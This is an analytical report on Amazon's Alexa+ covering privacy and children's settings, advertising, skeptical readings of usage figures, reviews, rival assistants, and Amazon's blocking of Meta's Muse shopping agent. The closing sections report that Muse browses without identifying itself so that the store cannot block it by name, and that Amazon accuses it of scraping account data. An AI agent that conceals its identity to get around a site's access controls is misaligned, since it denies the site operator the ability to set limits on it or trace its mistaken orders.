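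The strictest recording setting disables voice ID, so a household can no longer limit purchases to recognised voices, and Alexa cannot apply a child's settings by recognising the child. A parent who wants both privacy and parental controls has to set up a separate Echo in children's mode.

Deleting a transcript does not necessarily delete the information Alexa+ gathered from the conversation. Amazon says it may keep information that users provided, records of actions, and products they searched for, partly to remember their preferences. Alexa+ could therefore still have a record that a user likes Thai food after the user deletes the conversation in which they said so. Amazon may also keep models it trained on the data. If a user reports a problem with a reply, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text.

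Employees review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions to check whether Alexa understood them. If 100 million people made five requests a day, reviewing even one in 100,000 would mean 5,000 reviews a day. Popular Science cites an older Bloomberg report that some employees listened to around 1,000 clips per shift. Amazon lists the control over recordings among its safeguards for this process, but says it covers voice recordings, so it is unclear whether employees can still read the transcripts.

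### Children's recordings

Amazon Kids, the version of Alexa for children, requires a parent's permission under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law that covers children under 13. Amazon Kids turns off voice purchasing and limits calls and messages to contacts the parent approves. Parents can review and delete the child's recordings, but Amazon may use the recordings to train its models until they are deleted. Amazon says it does not sell children's personal information for advertising.

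These rules apply only when Alexa identifies the speaker as a child. If it fails to recognise the voice on an ordinary Echo, the child gets the adult assistant without parental controls. Turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device avoids this, but adults who use it then get the children's version too.

In 2023, Amazon paid $25 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa* also links the payment to employees' access to Ring footage, but that was a separate case. Both cases predate Alexa+, so they are evidence about Amazon's past conduct, not about how it handles recordings today.

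### Where advertising has appeared

On July 31, 2025, Andy Jassy told investors that advertising could "over time" help people discover products in longer Alexa+ conversations and bring in revenue, according to Straight Arrow News' *Amazon’s CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations*. Fifteen days later, Amazon Ads, the company's advertising business, announced in *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) that US customers who asked Alexa+ about products on an Echo Show would get a mix of sponsored and unpaid suggestions.

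Advertising spread next to film searches. From October 2025, a request such as "show me comedy movies" could bring up a sponsored tile beside the ordinary results (Amazon Ads, *Alexa+ tests entertainment content discovery through conversational AI*, 2025). In April 2026, Alexa+ became a standard part of new campaigns for these tiles (*Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available*, 2026). In June, advertisers who book their own campaigns gained access to the tiles on Alexa+ (*Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+*, 2026).

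By then Amazon also had "Conversational Ads", which insert a brand's message into the conversation as audio or a still image. Amazon automatically enrolls companies that already advertise products on Amazon, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). On June 23, 2026, Amazon added ads that let people complete a purchase. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) lists the first advertisers as Papa Johns and the musicians Beck, Jill Scott and Omar Courtz. Someone who sees a concert ad on an Echo Show can ask about seats and prices, then buy tickets without leaving the ad.

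PPC Land's *Amazon opens Alexa ad inventory to self service buyers* (2026) describes how Amazon consistently launches Alexa+ features without advertising and adds it later, so features without ads today may not stay that way.

The most visible ads appear on the Echo Show's home screen, without any conversation with Alexa. They fill the display when the user is more than four feet away and shrink to a single card when the user comes closer, according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa Home Screen*. Tom's Guide's *Obnoxious full-screen ads are making the Amazon Echo Show useless* reported that they appeared even between people's own photos. Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices* confirms that users can swipe an ad away but cannot turn ads off. In Engadget's *Don’t buy an Echo Show (you can have mine)*, the reviewer unplugged the device over this and noted that Kindle buyers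 who accept ads at least get $20 off.

### What Amazon uses to choose the ads

Amazon says that requests can influence advertising. For example, someone who asks for recipe ideas might get ads for cooking utensils. Washington University in St. Louis reported that its researcher Umar Iqbal had already studied how Amazon infers people's interests from their use of smart speakers and uses those interests to target ads.

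Users can turn off interest-based ads from Amazon on Alexa, but they will still get other ads. The setting does not cover ads on Fire TV or Amazon Music, even when someone uses Alexa to control those services. Outside developers also receive advertising IDs, which differ for each developer and device. Users can reset these IDs and can tell developers not to build advertising profiles with them, but Amazon leaves it to the developers to comply with that request.

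It is less clear how much Alexa+'s memory affects advertising. In Amazon's pizza example, the customer responds to an ad and Alexa+ suggests a large pepperoni because it remembers the customer's favourite toppings. Memory helps make the sale, but Amazon does not say that it used memory to choose the ad.

A more serious fear is that Amazon will choose ads using private emails, uploaded documents or camera footage. There is no documented case of this in Alexa+, but Amazon's wording doesn't rule it out. The company says it uses emails and attachments to "personalize" its services, a word it also uses for advertising.

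### Why a short answer makes a paid place worth more

A person who searches Amazon's website can scroll past a sponsored product and compare dozens of others, whereas an assistant narrows the choices first. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) cites research by Workflow Labs which found that Amazon's shopping assistant reduces a page of roughly 50 products to about five.

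The table shows what share of a shopper's attention one sponsored product would get under two simple assumptions. In the first, every product gets equal attention. In the second, the sponsored product comes first and each later product gets 10 percent less attention than the one before it.

| Products offered | Equal attention | Sponsored product first, attention falling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 10% |
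| 5 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The top product on a long page already gets more attention than the others, so going from 50 products to five matters less to the top advertiser than it would if shoppers looked at every product equally. Going from five to one matters a great deal in either case. Attention doesn't guarantee a sale, and a user who dislikes the only suggestion can ask for another, but asking takes more effort than glancing down a page. Amazon also says Fire TV viewers already choose the top recommendation more often than they did with the original Alexa.

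Amazon's sales figures are weaker evidence of the ads' effect. On the company's second-quarter earnings call in 2026, Jassy said that shoppers who click a "Sponsored Prompt", an ad that opens a conversation about a product, buy 48 percent more often than those who don't. People who click are probably already more interested in the product, so the ad may account for only part of the difference. Amazon sells these prompts in Alexa for Shopping, not in Alexa+.

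The formats that Amazon has described in most detail show paid suggestions beside unpaid ones on a screen, where a "Sponsored" label can mark the paid ones. Disclosure is harder in audio ads because a listener can't see a label or the alternatives. Amazon Ads does not explain in its description of the audio format how Alexa+ will make clear that a company has paid for what the listener is hearing.

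## How much is Alexa+ used, and what do users and reviewers think of it?

Advertisers want to know how many people use Alexa+ and how often. Amazon has published a lot about how often people use it but very little about the number of users. Nearly all its figures are ratios, such as "more than twice as much", that compare Alexa+ with the original Alexa without giving the number of requests for either.

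Amazon included one of these ratios in its launch announcement on February 4, 2026, and Daniel Rausch gave Perez several more in an interview that day. A figure for purchases followed in March, in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). Andy Jassy repeated some of the ratios in the letter to shareholders that Amazon published in the spring. More came with the quarterly results that Amazon (2026) released on July 30 and with the free Fire TV offer in August, whose figures Rijo examined. The earliest ratio is second-hand, from Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?*

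| Date | Amazon's claim | Compared with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Customers use Alexa+ "four times more", as Technology Magazine put it | Original Alexa | What Amazon counted |
| February 2026 | Interactions more than doubled; two to three times more conversations | Original Alexa | The period, and whether the same people are on both sides |
| February 2026 | Music streams up 25%; recipe use up fivefold | For music, the time before the upgrade | The starting level and the period |
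| March 2026 | Three times as many purchases on devices | Original Alexa | How many people buy anything this way |
| Spring 2026 | People talk to Alexa twice as much, and for longer | Presumably the original Alexa | The period |
| July 2026 | People who have tried Alexa+ join Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate | Presumably people who haven't tried it | Both rates |
| August 2026 | Fire TV users talk nearly twice as much and pick the top result over 40% more | Original Alexa | The starting rate and the period |

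The "four times" figure is probably wrong or incomplete. It is about double what Amazon claimed a few months later, and Amazon is unlikely to have chosen to switch to a less flattering number. The magazine may have left out a qualifier, such as that the figure applied only to shopping.

### How interactions can double

The number of interactions can double without a household getting more done. For example, a household might use the original Alexa for ten tasks a day, with one command each. If it does the same tasks with Alexa+, but five of them, such as choosing a film or planning dinner, take three turns each because the assistant asks questions, it has 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20 interactions. Some of the extra turns may even be failures, since someone who has to ask three times to cancel an alarm produces three interactions.

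Alexa+ can also reduce the count, because a household that combines several commands in one sentence may get more help from fewer interactions.

If Amazon counts a whole exchange as one conversation, extra turns don't explain Rausch's figure for conversations. But Perez writes "conversations" where the announcement uses "interacting", and both words may describe the same measurement.

The other difficulty is that people with early access to Alexa+ may already have been heavier Alexa users. For example, 200 of 1,000 Echo owners might make 20 requests a day and the rest five, for an average of eight. If Amazon admitted 200 people to early access and the heavy users were keener to join, that group would probably average more than eight requests a day even if Alexa+ didn't change anyone's usage.

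| Group | Heavy users | Light users | Average requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to Alexa+ | 120 | 80 | 14 |
| Still on the original Alexa | 80 | 720 | 6.5 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, people with Alexa+ make more than twice as many requests as the others, although nobody has changed their habits. A real difference in the same direction is plausible, because many early users had joined a waitlist, and people who hardly talk to their Echo have little reason to do that.

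Comparing the same people before and after the upgrade would solve this problem, though it would still include the first weeks, when people try features because they are new. Amazon admitted people from the waitlist in waves, so it could have made a better comparison between those who had got in and those still waiting, who were presumably just as keen. Amazon didn't say in the announcement which comparison it made.

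The ratio may also have fallen over time, from "more than twice" in February to "twice" in the spring and "nearly" twice on Fire TV in August. A fall would be expected if enthusiasts had raised the early figure and automatic upgrades then brought in everyone else. The evidence is thin, because Jassy may just have been rounding and Fire TV is only one kind of device.

At least some of the increase is probably real, since Alexa+ can answer questions that the original couldn't, and Jassy writes that people now talk to it about a wider range of topics. But the published figures don't show how much of the doubling came from extra turns and keen early users.

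### Music, purchases and Prime

The music figure is more believable than most. Perez reports that streams rose by 25 percent after customers upgraded, so the figure probably compares the same people before and after, in which case a surplus of heavy users can't explain the rise. The increase is also modest, and people already played music on Alexa. However, Christmas music could have contributed if the measurement ran into December, and a wrong song followed by the right one may count as two streams.

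The fivefold growth in recipe use is harder to interpret, because very few people may have used the feature before. Rausch gave Perez no figures for bookings and other agentic tasks, which are the abilities Amazon advertises most. Amazon would probably have published those figures if they were impressive.

As with recipes, a large increase in purchases can still leave the total small. EMARKETER's *Early Alexa+ use shows agentic voice drives sales* attributes the tripling to letting people compare and buy within one conversation. That may be right, but if 100 Echo owners together used to make two purchases a month, they would now make six, and nearly all of them would still shop some other way. Part of the increase also comes from people talking to Alexa more. If interactions doubled and purchases tripled, purchases per interaction rose by only half.

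The Prime figure compares how often people join. If 4 percent of the comparison group joined Prime in some period, a rate 25 percent higher would be 5 percent. The difference depends heavily on who tries Alexa+, and people who try an Amazon assistant are probably already more interested in Amazon's services. But Alexa+ could also be persuading some of them to join, since Prime costs less than Alexa+ alone for a person who wants it on an Echo.

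Fast Company's *Amazon wants Alexa+ to be the reason you keep Prime* reports a 110 percent surge in US searches for how to cancel Prime. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, which concerns people joining rather than people thinking of leaving. The searches are also poor evidence about Alexa+, because people look up how to cancel for many reasons, including price.

### How many people use it

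In July 2026, Amazon reported "hundreds of millions of customers now using new Alexa experiences". That category is broader than Alexa+, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the tens of millions in February. Amazon had recently combined its shopping assistant, Rufus, with Alexa+ technology under the name Alexa for Shopping. Jassy told investors that over 350 million customers had used that product in the previous 12 months, according to Amazon's (2026) excerpt of the call. Rufus had already passed 300 million by February, according to Amazon's (2026) fourth-quarter results. Shoppers asking questions in Amazon's store could therefore account for all of the "hundreds of millions", and Alexa+ itself could still have only tens of millions of users.

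Amazon's earlier results don't establish how many people use Alexa+. The highlights of the February release, which came out a day after the launch, contain no count of Alexa+ users, and neither do those of the April release from Amazon (2026). Amazon (2025) gave a vague figure specifically for Alexa+ in July 2025, when it quoted Jassy as saying the service had expanded to "millions of customers".

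The 600 million in Jassy's letter are "active endpoints", which include cars, offices, Fire TV and Prime Video, rather than people. The same letter gives a figure of over 900 million weekly active users for ChatGPT. A similar figure for Alexa+, counting each person once over a fixed period, would show how large its audience is.

### The top result on Fire TV

On August 19, 2026, the day Alexa+ became free on compatible Fire TV devices in the US, Amazon announced that viewers pick the assistant's top recommendation over 40 percent more often than they did with the original Alexa. Rijo pointed out that this doesn't mean 40 percent of viewers pick it. A 40 percent rise could take the share from 10 percent to 14 percent, or from 50 percent to 70 percent.

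It is also unclear whether the 40 percent figure describes the number of times viewers pick the top result or the share of searches that end with it. If viewers used to pick the top result in 30 of 100 searches and now pick it in 42 of 190, the number has risen 40 percent, but the share has fallen from 30 percent to 22 percent. Rijo takes the figure to mean a higher share, which is the more natural reading. Searches may also have grown more slowly than in this example, because the nearly doubled conversation on Fire TV includes questions about the weather and requests for timers. Amazon could settle this by publishing the share before and after.

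If the rate did rise, one possible reason is better recommendations. Another is that Alexa+ may offer fewer titles, which would make people more likely to pick the first one even if the suggestions were no better. People also don't always enjoy the films they pick, and someone who stops after ten minutes may count the same as someone who watches to the end.

The figures also predate the free offer, so they mostly describe people who had Alexa+ through Prime, a subscription or early access. These people may use it differently from those who suddenly got it on their televisions.

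### How many people went back

Rausch told Perez that a low single-digit percentage of customers had returned to the original Alexa. Perez reasonably took this to mean that most customers were not unhappy enough to give up on Alexa+.

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so 3 percent is still at least 600,000 people. If one in a hundred of those 600,000 complained on Reddit, there would be 6,000 complaints. A large number of complaints therefore doesn't mean that Rausch's figure is false, though forum posts can still show what goes wrong with Alexa+.

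The figure probably understates dissatisfaction, though it's unclear by how much. Amazon had started upgrading Prime members automatically only weeks earlier, so many of them had little time to form an opinion. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes Reddit users who couldn't switch back because the command didn't work, even after several attempts. They would count as people who stayed, as would anyone who stopped talking to their Echo.

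A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Alexa+ users would be a good way to check how many have gone back to the original Alexa. If 3 percent had, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. The survey could also show whether the others had tried to leave. Amazon measured testers' satisfaction in 2024, and the score fell short of the target. The launch announcement contains no newer score.

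### What reviewers thought

Early reviewers were mostly impressed, with reservations. After 24 hours with Alexa+, Pattison Tuohy called it "an entirely new assistant", with a lot to love and some things to fix. Del Rey (2025), who had regularly used the original Alexa, described his article as a first impression, not a formal product review. In late 2025, Consumer Reports found Alexa+ a big step forward, especially for controlling a smart home, but its reviewer ran into the odd glitches common in AI chatbots.

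First impressions of Alexa+ tend to be too favorable, because users can tell within a day that it understands ordinary speech but need longer to find out how often it mishandles alarms.

Opinions remained divided after the US release. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (July 2026) recommended Alexa+ partly because conversations feel more natural. The article also says users have complained of wrong answers, chattiness and lag, though some of these complaints date from early access. David Pogue came to the opposite conclusion that summer, after about half of his requests failed.

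The harshest review from a long-standing user is mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (November 2026). Martin Thalberg, who has had Alexa for years and owns several Echo devices, switched Alexa+ off in annoyance after a week. He had used the original Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio, and was often irritated by how little it understood. But he writes that he only needed it to work, and he thinks Amazon has spoiled the part that did. He was using the German version, which is newer than the American one and may be less polished.

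His complaint partly explains why reviewers disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household gives 20 simple commands a day, and that the old Alexa got 99 percent of them right while Alexa+ gets 96 percent right. Both rates sound good, but the household would have four failures every five days instead of one. If the family mostly uses Alexa to switch on lamps, a clever new routine once a month won't make up for that. Someone who had given up on routines because of the app's menus could easily feel the opposite, which fits the praise from Consumer Reports' reviewer for home automation.

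### What Amazon changed

| Complaint | Amazon's response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ interrupts | It asks "Is that for me?" when unsure | The question can interrupt too |
| It talks too much | Personality styles, including Brief, by the end of April 2026 | BGR still listed chattiness in July |
| The voice is different | Setup now explains how to change it | The old voice has more inflection than before |
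| It is slow | The Verge's reviewer found it much faster by summer 2026 | Other reviewers still noticed delays |
| Simple requests fail | Amazon told Pogue it had begun fixing several bugs | Thalberg gave up on it in November |
| Nobody asked for the upgrade | Users can go back afterwards | They could not refuse it beforehand |

Amazon dealt with the voice most thoroughly. Alexa+ has eight voices, including a version of the original, but people who want exactly the old voice have to leave Alexa+. Amazon also changed the introduction so that Alexa demonstrates the old voice and then switches back. Consumer Reports' reviewer picked a livelier voice, but his wife didn't like it, and he went back to the version of the original, which he thought sounded more natural than it used to.

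BGR found that some users enjoy an assistant that speaks more like a person, so letting people choose how talkative Alexa+ is works better than making it terse for everyone. When Perez asked in February whether users would be able to change its personality, Rausch said only "Stay tuned". Amazon added the setting within three months, though it mainly helps users who know it exists.

Some Prime members also felt monitored when Alexa began speaking without being asked after the automatic upgrade, according to a PCMag report cited by EMARKETER. Follow-Up Mode probably caused at least some of this, since owners who never chose Alexa+ have no reason to expect an Echo to keep listening after a reply.

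TechRepublic found that Reddit users tended to mind the automatic upgrades more than Alexa+'s other faults, but Amazon changed the upgrades least. In August, Amazon also upgraded Fire TV devices automatically.

Amazon told Perez in February that it would keep the option to return to the original Alexa but couldn't say for how long. If Amazon withdraws the option, the share of customers going back will drop to zero, regardless of what they think of Alexa+.

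## How does Alexa+ compare with Gemini, ChatGPT, Siri and Meta's Muse?

People who are unhappy with Alexa+ can also switch to another company's assistant. For lamps, timers and music, the obvious alternatives are Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri. For errands such as booking a trip or buying a present, Alexa+ competes with ChatGPT and, since September 2026, with personal agents from Meta and OpenAI. Amazon's position is much stronger in the home than in errands.

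### The field on February 4, 2026

Apple was the furthest behind when Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. In June 2024, it had announced a rebuilt Siri that would draw on a user's messages and appointments and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple planned to release it with iOS 18.4 in spring 2025 but missed that date. In late 2025, chief executive Tim Cook suggested that the new Siri would arrive in 2026, according to AppleInsider. Other reports put the release in March or April, though Apple's engineers reportedly doubted it would be ready.

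Apple had also turned to a competitor. In January 2026, it and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. The existing Siri could still control household devices, including the kitchen curtain that Alexa+ had trouble finding, so a household that only wanted to operate its devices lost little from Apple's delay.

Google's approach was closer to Amazon's. In October 2025, it began replacing Google Assistant, its counterpart to the original Alexa, with Gemini for Home on speakers and displays in the US. Like Amazon, it started with an early-access phase, which was still running when Amazon's ended.

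OpenAI had offered spoken conversation for much longer than Amazon. It announced voice for ChatGPT on September 25, 2023, five days after Amazon demonstrated "Let's chat", and paying customers could use it within weeks. Amazon's customers waited until 2025 or 2026 for something similar. OpenAI had an easier job because it had no old voice assistant to replace and no smart home devices to keep working. Since July 2025, paying users had also been able to have ChatGPT operate websites for them.

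### The agents that arrived in the autumn

Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026. People message it as they would a friend, in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each person's Muse has its own virtual machine.

The machine has its own browser, so Muse can fill in forms on websites and keep working after the person closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives selling a car and lowering a bill as examples of longer jobs. Alexa+ mostly acts through companies that have agreed to connect to it, whereas Muse can at least try any website. Muse can therefore attempt far more tasks, but it is more exposed to the pop-ups, changed layouts and blocks that make websites hard for agents to use.

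Muse requests the user's approval before each purchase. It can then pay with a single-use card number through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link covers lost or damaged items and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. This seems to protect buyers better than Alexa+ does for purchases outside Amazon, where Amazon refers customers with problems to the seller.

Meta also says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, whereas requests to Alexa can influence the ads Amazon shows. However, this is a promise from a company that depends on advertising revenue, and Meta may use the conversations to train its models unless people opt out.

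OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive plans. On December 2, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

| Assistant | Date of the information | Release and price | Models and devices | Home control | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
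| Alexa+ | February to December 2026 | Open to everyone in the US; free with Prime, otherwise $19.99 a month on an Echo | Nova and Claude; Echo, Fire TV, web, phone app | Yes | Restaurant tables, rides, takeout, tickets, home services |
| Gemini for Home | October 2025 | US early access; basic version free, open-ended conversation from $10 a month | Gemini; Google's speakers and displays | Yes | Mostly media, calendars and lists |
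| ChatGPT voice | February 2026 | Released in 2023; free with limits | OpenAI's models; phones, computers, web | None built in | Websites, for paying users |
| Dots | December 2026 | Included in plans from $20 a month | From OpenAI | Not a home assistant | Web, email and purchases through connected accounts |
| Rebuilt Siri | February 4, 2026 | Not released; Apple planned it for 2026 | Models based on Gemini; Apple devices | Already in the existing Siri | Apple had promised tasks inside apps |
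| Muse | September 2026 | US release; free for most uses, with paid plans | Muse Spark; phones, web, WhatsApp | Not among the uses Meta announced | Websites, email, travel, shopping |

### Why the user numbers are hard to compare

The research firm EMARKETER estimated that in 2025 Google Assistant had 92.4 million US users, Siri had 87 million and Alexa had 77.6 million. These groups overlap, since many people use Siri on a phone and Alexa in the kitchen. Google and Apple probably had more users because their assistants are built into phones.

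EMARKETER forecast that 22.7 percent of the US population, or roughly 78 million of about 343 million people, would use Alexa in 2026, almost the same number as the year before. The firm therefore seems to have expected Alexa+ to change the service for existing users without attracting many new ones.

The companies' own figures measure different things, such as weekly users for ChatGPT and customers over no stated period for Alexa+. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse. Some of them may have tried it only once, but Muse did spread quickly, reaching that figure in about six weeks. Alexa+ reached about one million people in its first three months, but Amazon was limiting access, while Meta wanted as many users as it could get.

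### How they did in the same tests

Alexa+ came out ahead of its rivals in two of three outside tests, and the third, Bernstein's purchasing test, had no winner. Alexa+ was faster than Gemini for Home at the one household request Pattison Tuohy tested. It also resisted the false claims in NewsGuard's test better than ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live, which did about equally badly.

These results fit the idea that Amazon is strongest in the home, but they give no evidence that Alexa+ is better at errands. None of the three tests included Muse, which may now be Alexa+'s most direct competitor for errands.

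### What Amazon has and what it lacks

Amazon's biggest advantage is the hundreds of millions of Alexa devices that people already own. Most could run Alexa+, so Amazon could bring it into homes without persuading people to buy a new speaker. OpenAI and Meta have nothing comparable in the home, but Google does, which makes Gemini for Home the closest rival to Alexa+ there.

Alexa+ also comes with Prime, so members don't have to decide whether an assistant is worth a separate subscription. This advantage is weaker against Muse and ChatGPT, which have free versions that require no membership. Someone without Prime can have Muse run an errand for free but needs a subscription to speak to Alexa+ on an Echo.

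Alexa+'s most obvious weakness is that Amazon doesn't make a phone. Its only attempt, the Fire Phone of 2014, lasted about a year. Apple and Google can build an assistant into the phone's own software, with access to messages, contacts and location, but Alexa+ is just an ordinary app. This limits it more in running errands than in controlling lights. In summer 2026, for example, Alexa+ still couldn't send texts.

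Meta doesn't make a phone either, but it gets around this by offering Muse through WhatsApp, which many people already open every day. The Muse app also quickly replaced ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's App Store, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon also has a widely used phone app, but people open it to shop.

Amazon's late start hurts it for a similar reason. By the time Alexa+ was available to all US users, people had spent more than three years getting used to typing questions into ChatGPT. Even if Alexa+ is just as good at planning a holiday, it can still lose out to ChatGPT because people don't think to ask it. People already go to Amazon's store to shop, though, and in 2026 the company started using the Alexa name there too.

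### Alexa for Shopping is not quite Alexa+

On May 13, 2026, Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in its US app and website and on Echo devices. It replaced Rufus, the shopping chatbot Amazon introduced in 2024. PPC Land (2026) describes it as combining Rufus's product knowledge with the personalisation in Alexa+. Customers don't need Prime, an Echo or the Alexa app to use its main features.

The two products share a memory across Echo devices and Amazon's shopping app. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) gives the example of a parent who plans a child's science fair project with an Echo, then opens the app and asks for the supplies without explaining the project again. A shopper can also set a price alert for a laptop in the app, hear from an Echo when the price drops and tell Alexa to buy it. Amazon says, in an announcement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026),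 that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions".

But Alexa for Shopping cannot replace the assistant on Echo. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* says that people who ask it to set a timer or turn on the living room lights may have to go to Alexa.com or the Alexa app instead. A person can therefore use Alexa for Shopping every week without ever using Alexa+.

Alexa for Shopping can also act with less supervision than Muse, which asks before each purchase. With Auto-Buy, a Prime member sets a target price, and the software orders the product when the price falls that low. It uses the customer's default card and address, then sends a notification. The customer has 24 hours to cancel the order for free, and the instruction stays active for six months unless they withdraw it. This suits someone who wants headphones as soon as they go on sale, but a customer who has since bought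 them elsewhere and forgotten the instruction could end up ordering a second pair.

Constantin reported in October that customers can also ask Alexa for Shopping to change delivery instructions, explain a refund or pause a recurring delivery. An outside agent could do these jobs only by navigating the customer's account pages.

### What the 400 million figure counts

On October 29, 2026, Amazon reported that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months. The product was called Rufus until May 13, more than halfway through that period. Amazon describes the change as a renaming, so the total almost certainly includes people who asked Rufus a question in the winter and never came back. The audience is large for a shopping assistant, but the total is very weak evidence about Alexa+ or about how many people use either product regularly.

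Amazon also said that interactions had grown 570 percent in a year. The number of users grew much more slowly, since Rufus already had more than 300 million in 2025. One likely reason is that the May launch let customers ask questions in the store's main search bar instead of opening a separate chatbot. If Amazon counts those questions as interactions, some of the growth comes from people typing in the search bar they already used.

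Andy Jassy said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50 percent more per order than those who don't. This could be true even if using the assistant doesn't lead anyone to spend more. For example, if an everyday order costs $30, an order that needs research costs $90, and one in ten orders by non-users needs research, non-users spend an average of $36 per order. If people use the assistant mainly when they have research to do, and four in ten of their orders need it, they spend an average of $54, which is 50 percent more.

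### How Amazon blocked Muse

When Meta released Muse, people could have it shop on Amazon for them. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday, September 20, twelve days after the release, Amazon began blocking Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon told users in a pop-up that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use, which its customers had agreed to.

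Amazon had tried other ways to keep agents out. In August 2025, it added crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file, PPC Land reported. This public file lists crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit, but it works only if the crawlers identify themselves and comply.

Amazon had also gone to court against Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser can shop for its users. On September 10, ten days before Amazon blocked Muse, a federal appeals court left in place a ruling that let Perplexity continue, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The day after the block, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

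Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, argues that Amazon fell back on the Conditions of Use cited in the pop-up because Muse gave no name to put in robots.txt and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, was no longer available. The contract has a drawback for Amazon because shoppers accepted it, but Meta may not have.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. A business relationship with Amazon doesn't seem to prevent a block, since Meta is a large customer of its cloud business.

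### Who should decide whether an agent may shop?

Amazon mainly argues that a store should decide whether to allow Muse. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. This standard is reasonable, and the comparison works because the restaurant gets the blame when an order goes wrong. But a delivery app also brings its own drivers and customers. Muse is more like a friend who borrows someone's login and orders what they asked for, and a store would not normally expect to approve the friend.

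When Amazon doesn't stock a product, its Buy for Me feature can buy it from another merchant for the customer. By Hendrickson's standard, those merchants should be free to refuse these purchases, which makes Amazon's position more awkward.

Amazon has a stronger case when it complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. A store that can't tell software from a person can't easily set limits for the software or work out who made a mistaken order. Amazon could block Muse by name if Meta identified it, which explains why Meta doesn't, but this is still unfair to the store.

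Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse "has no visibility" into passwords because they go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both claims can be true, since Meta's description confirms that it stores the passwords. Keeping them away from the model protects against the model leaking or misusing them, but does less for customers if somebody breaks into the storage.

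Amazon's complaint about quality is harder to accept. Jassy said in October 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, that outside agents offered no personalisation. After the block, Amazon likewise objected that agents show people products without regard to their history. But it also accuses Muse of scraping account data, a category that includes the purchase history an agent would need to personalise its suggestions. Amazon could share that history with the customer's permission, as it expects other companies to do when they connect to Alexa+.

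Advertising gives Amazon another reason to block shopping agents like Muse. People who search Amazon's store see sponsored products, and Muse skips most of them. Amazon (2026) put its advertising revenue at over $70 billion for the 12 months to March 2026, so losing one percent would cost it over $700 million a year. Perplexity, which had an obvious interest in making the accusation, said during its own dispute with Amazon that the company cares more about showing ads and steering purchases than about letting people buy efficiently. Protecting ad revenue is a better reason to block an agent than most of those Amazon has given, though Amazon could be acting for both kinds of reason.

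There is no sign yet that agents have done this damage. Amazon's advertising grew 11 percent in the third quarter, less than analysts expected, but Jassy told investors that outside agents were not the cause. Muse had access to the store for only 12 of the quarter's 92 days, which supports his claim.

On the same call, Jassy said few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". Zuckerberg had said a week earlier that shopping was the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200. If all 10 million people who had set Muse up were using it, that would be at least 2.5 million shoppers in two countries. That is few compared with the number of Amazon customers, but a lot for a product that is less than two months old and can't be used to shop on Amazon.

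Zuckerberg played down the dispute, saying that not everyone wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with companies on terms that suit them. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal to remove Amazon when asked. Walmart, Best Buy and the e-commerce company Shopify have agreed to work with Muse, but its users still have to buy from Amazon themselves.

Jassy has not ruled out a deal. He expects to work with general assistants that shop across many stores, which he calls horizontal agents, but wants Alexa for Shopping to remain the main assistant in Amazon's own store. He had also talked about partnerships with outside agents a year earlier, in October 2025.
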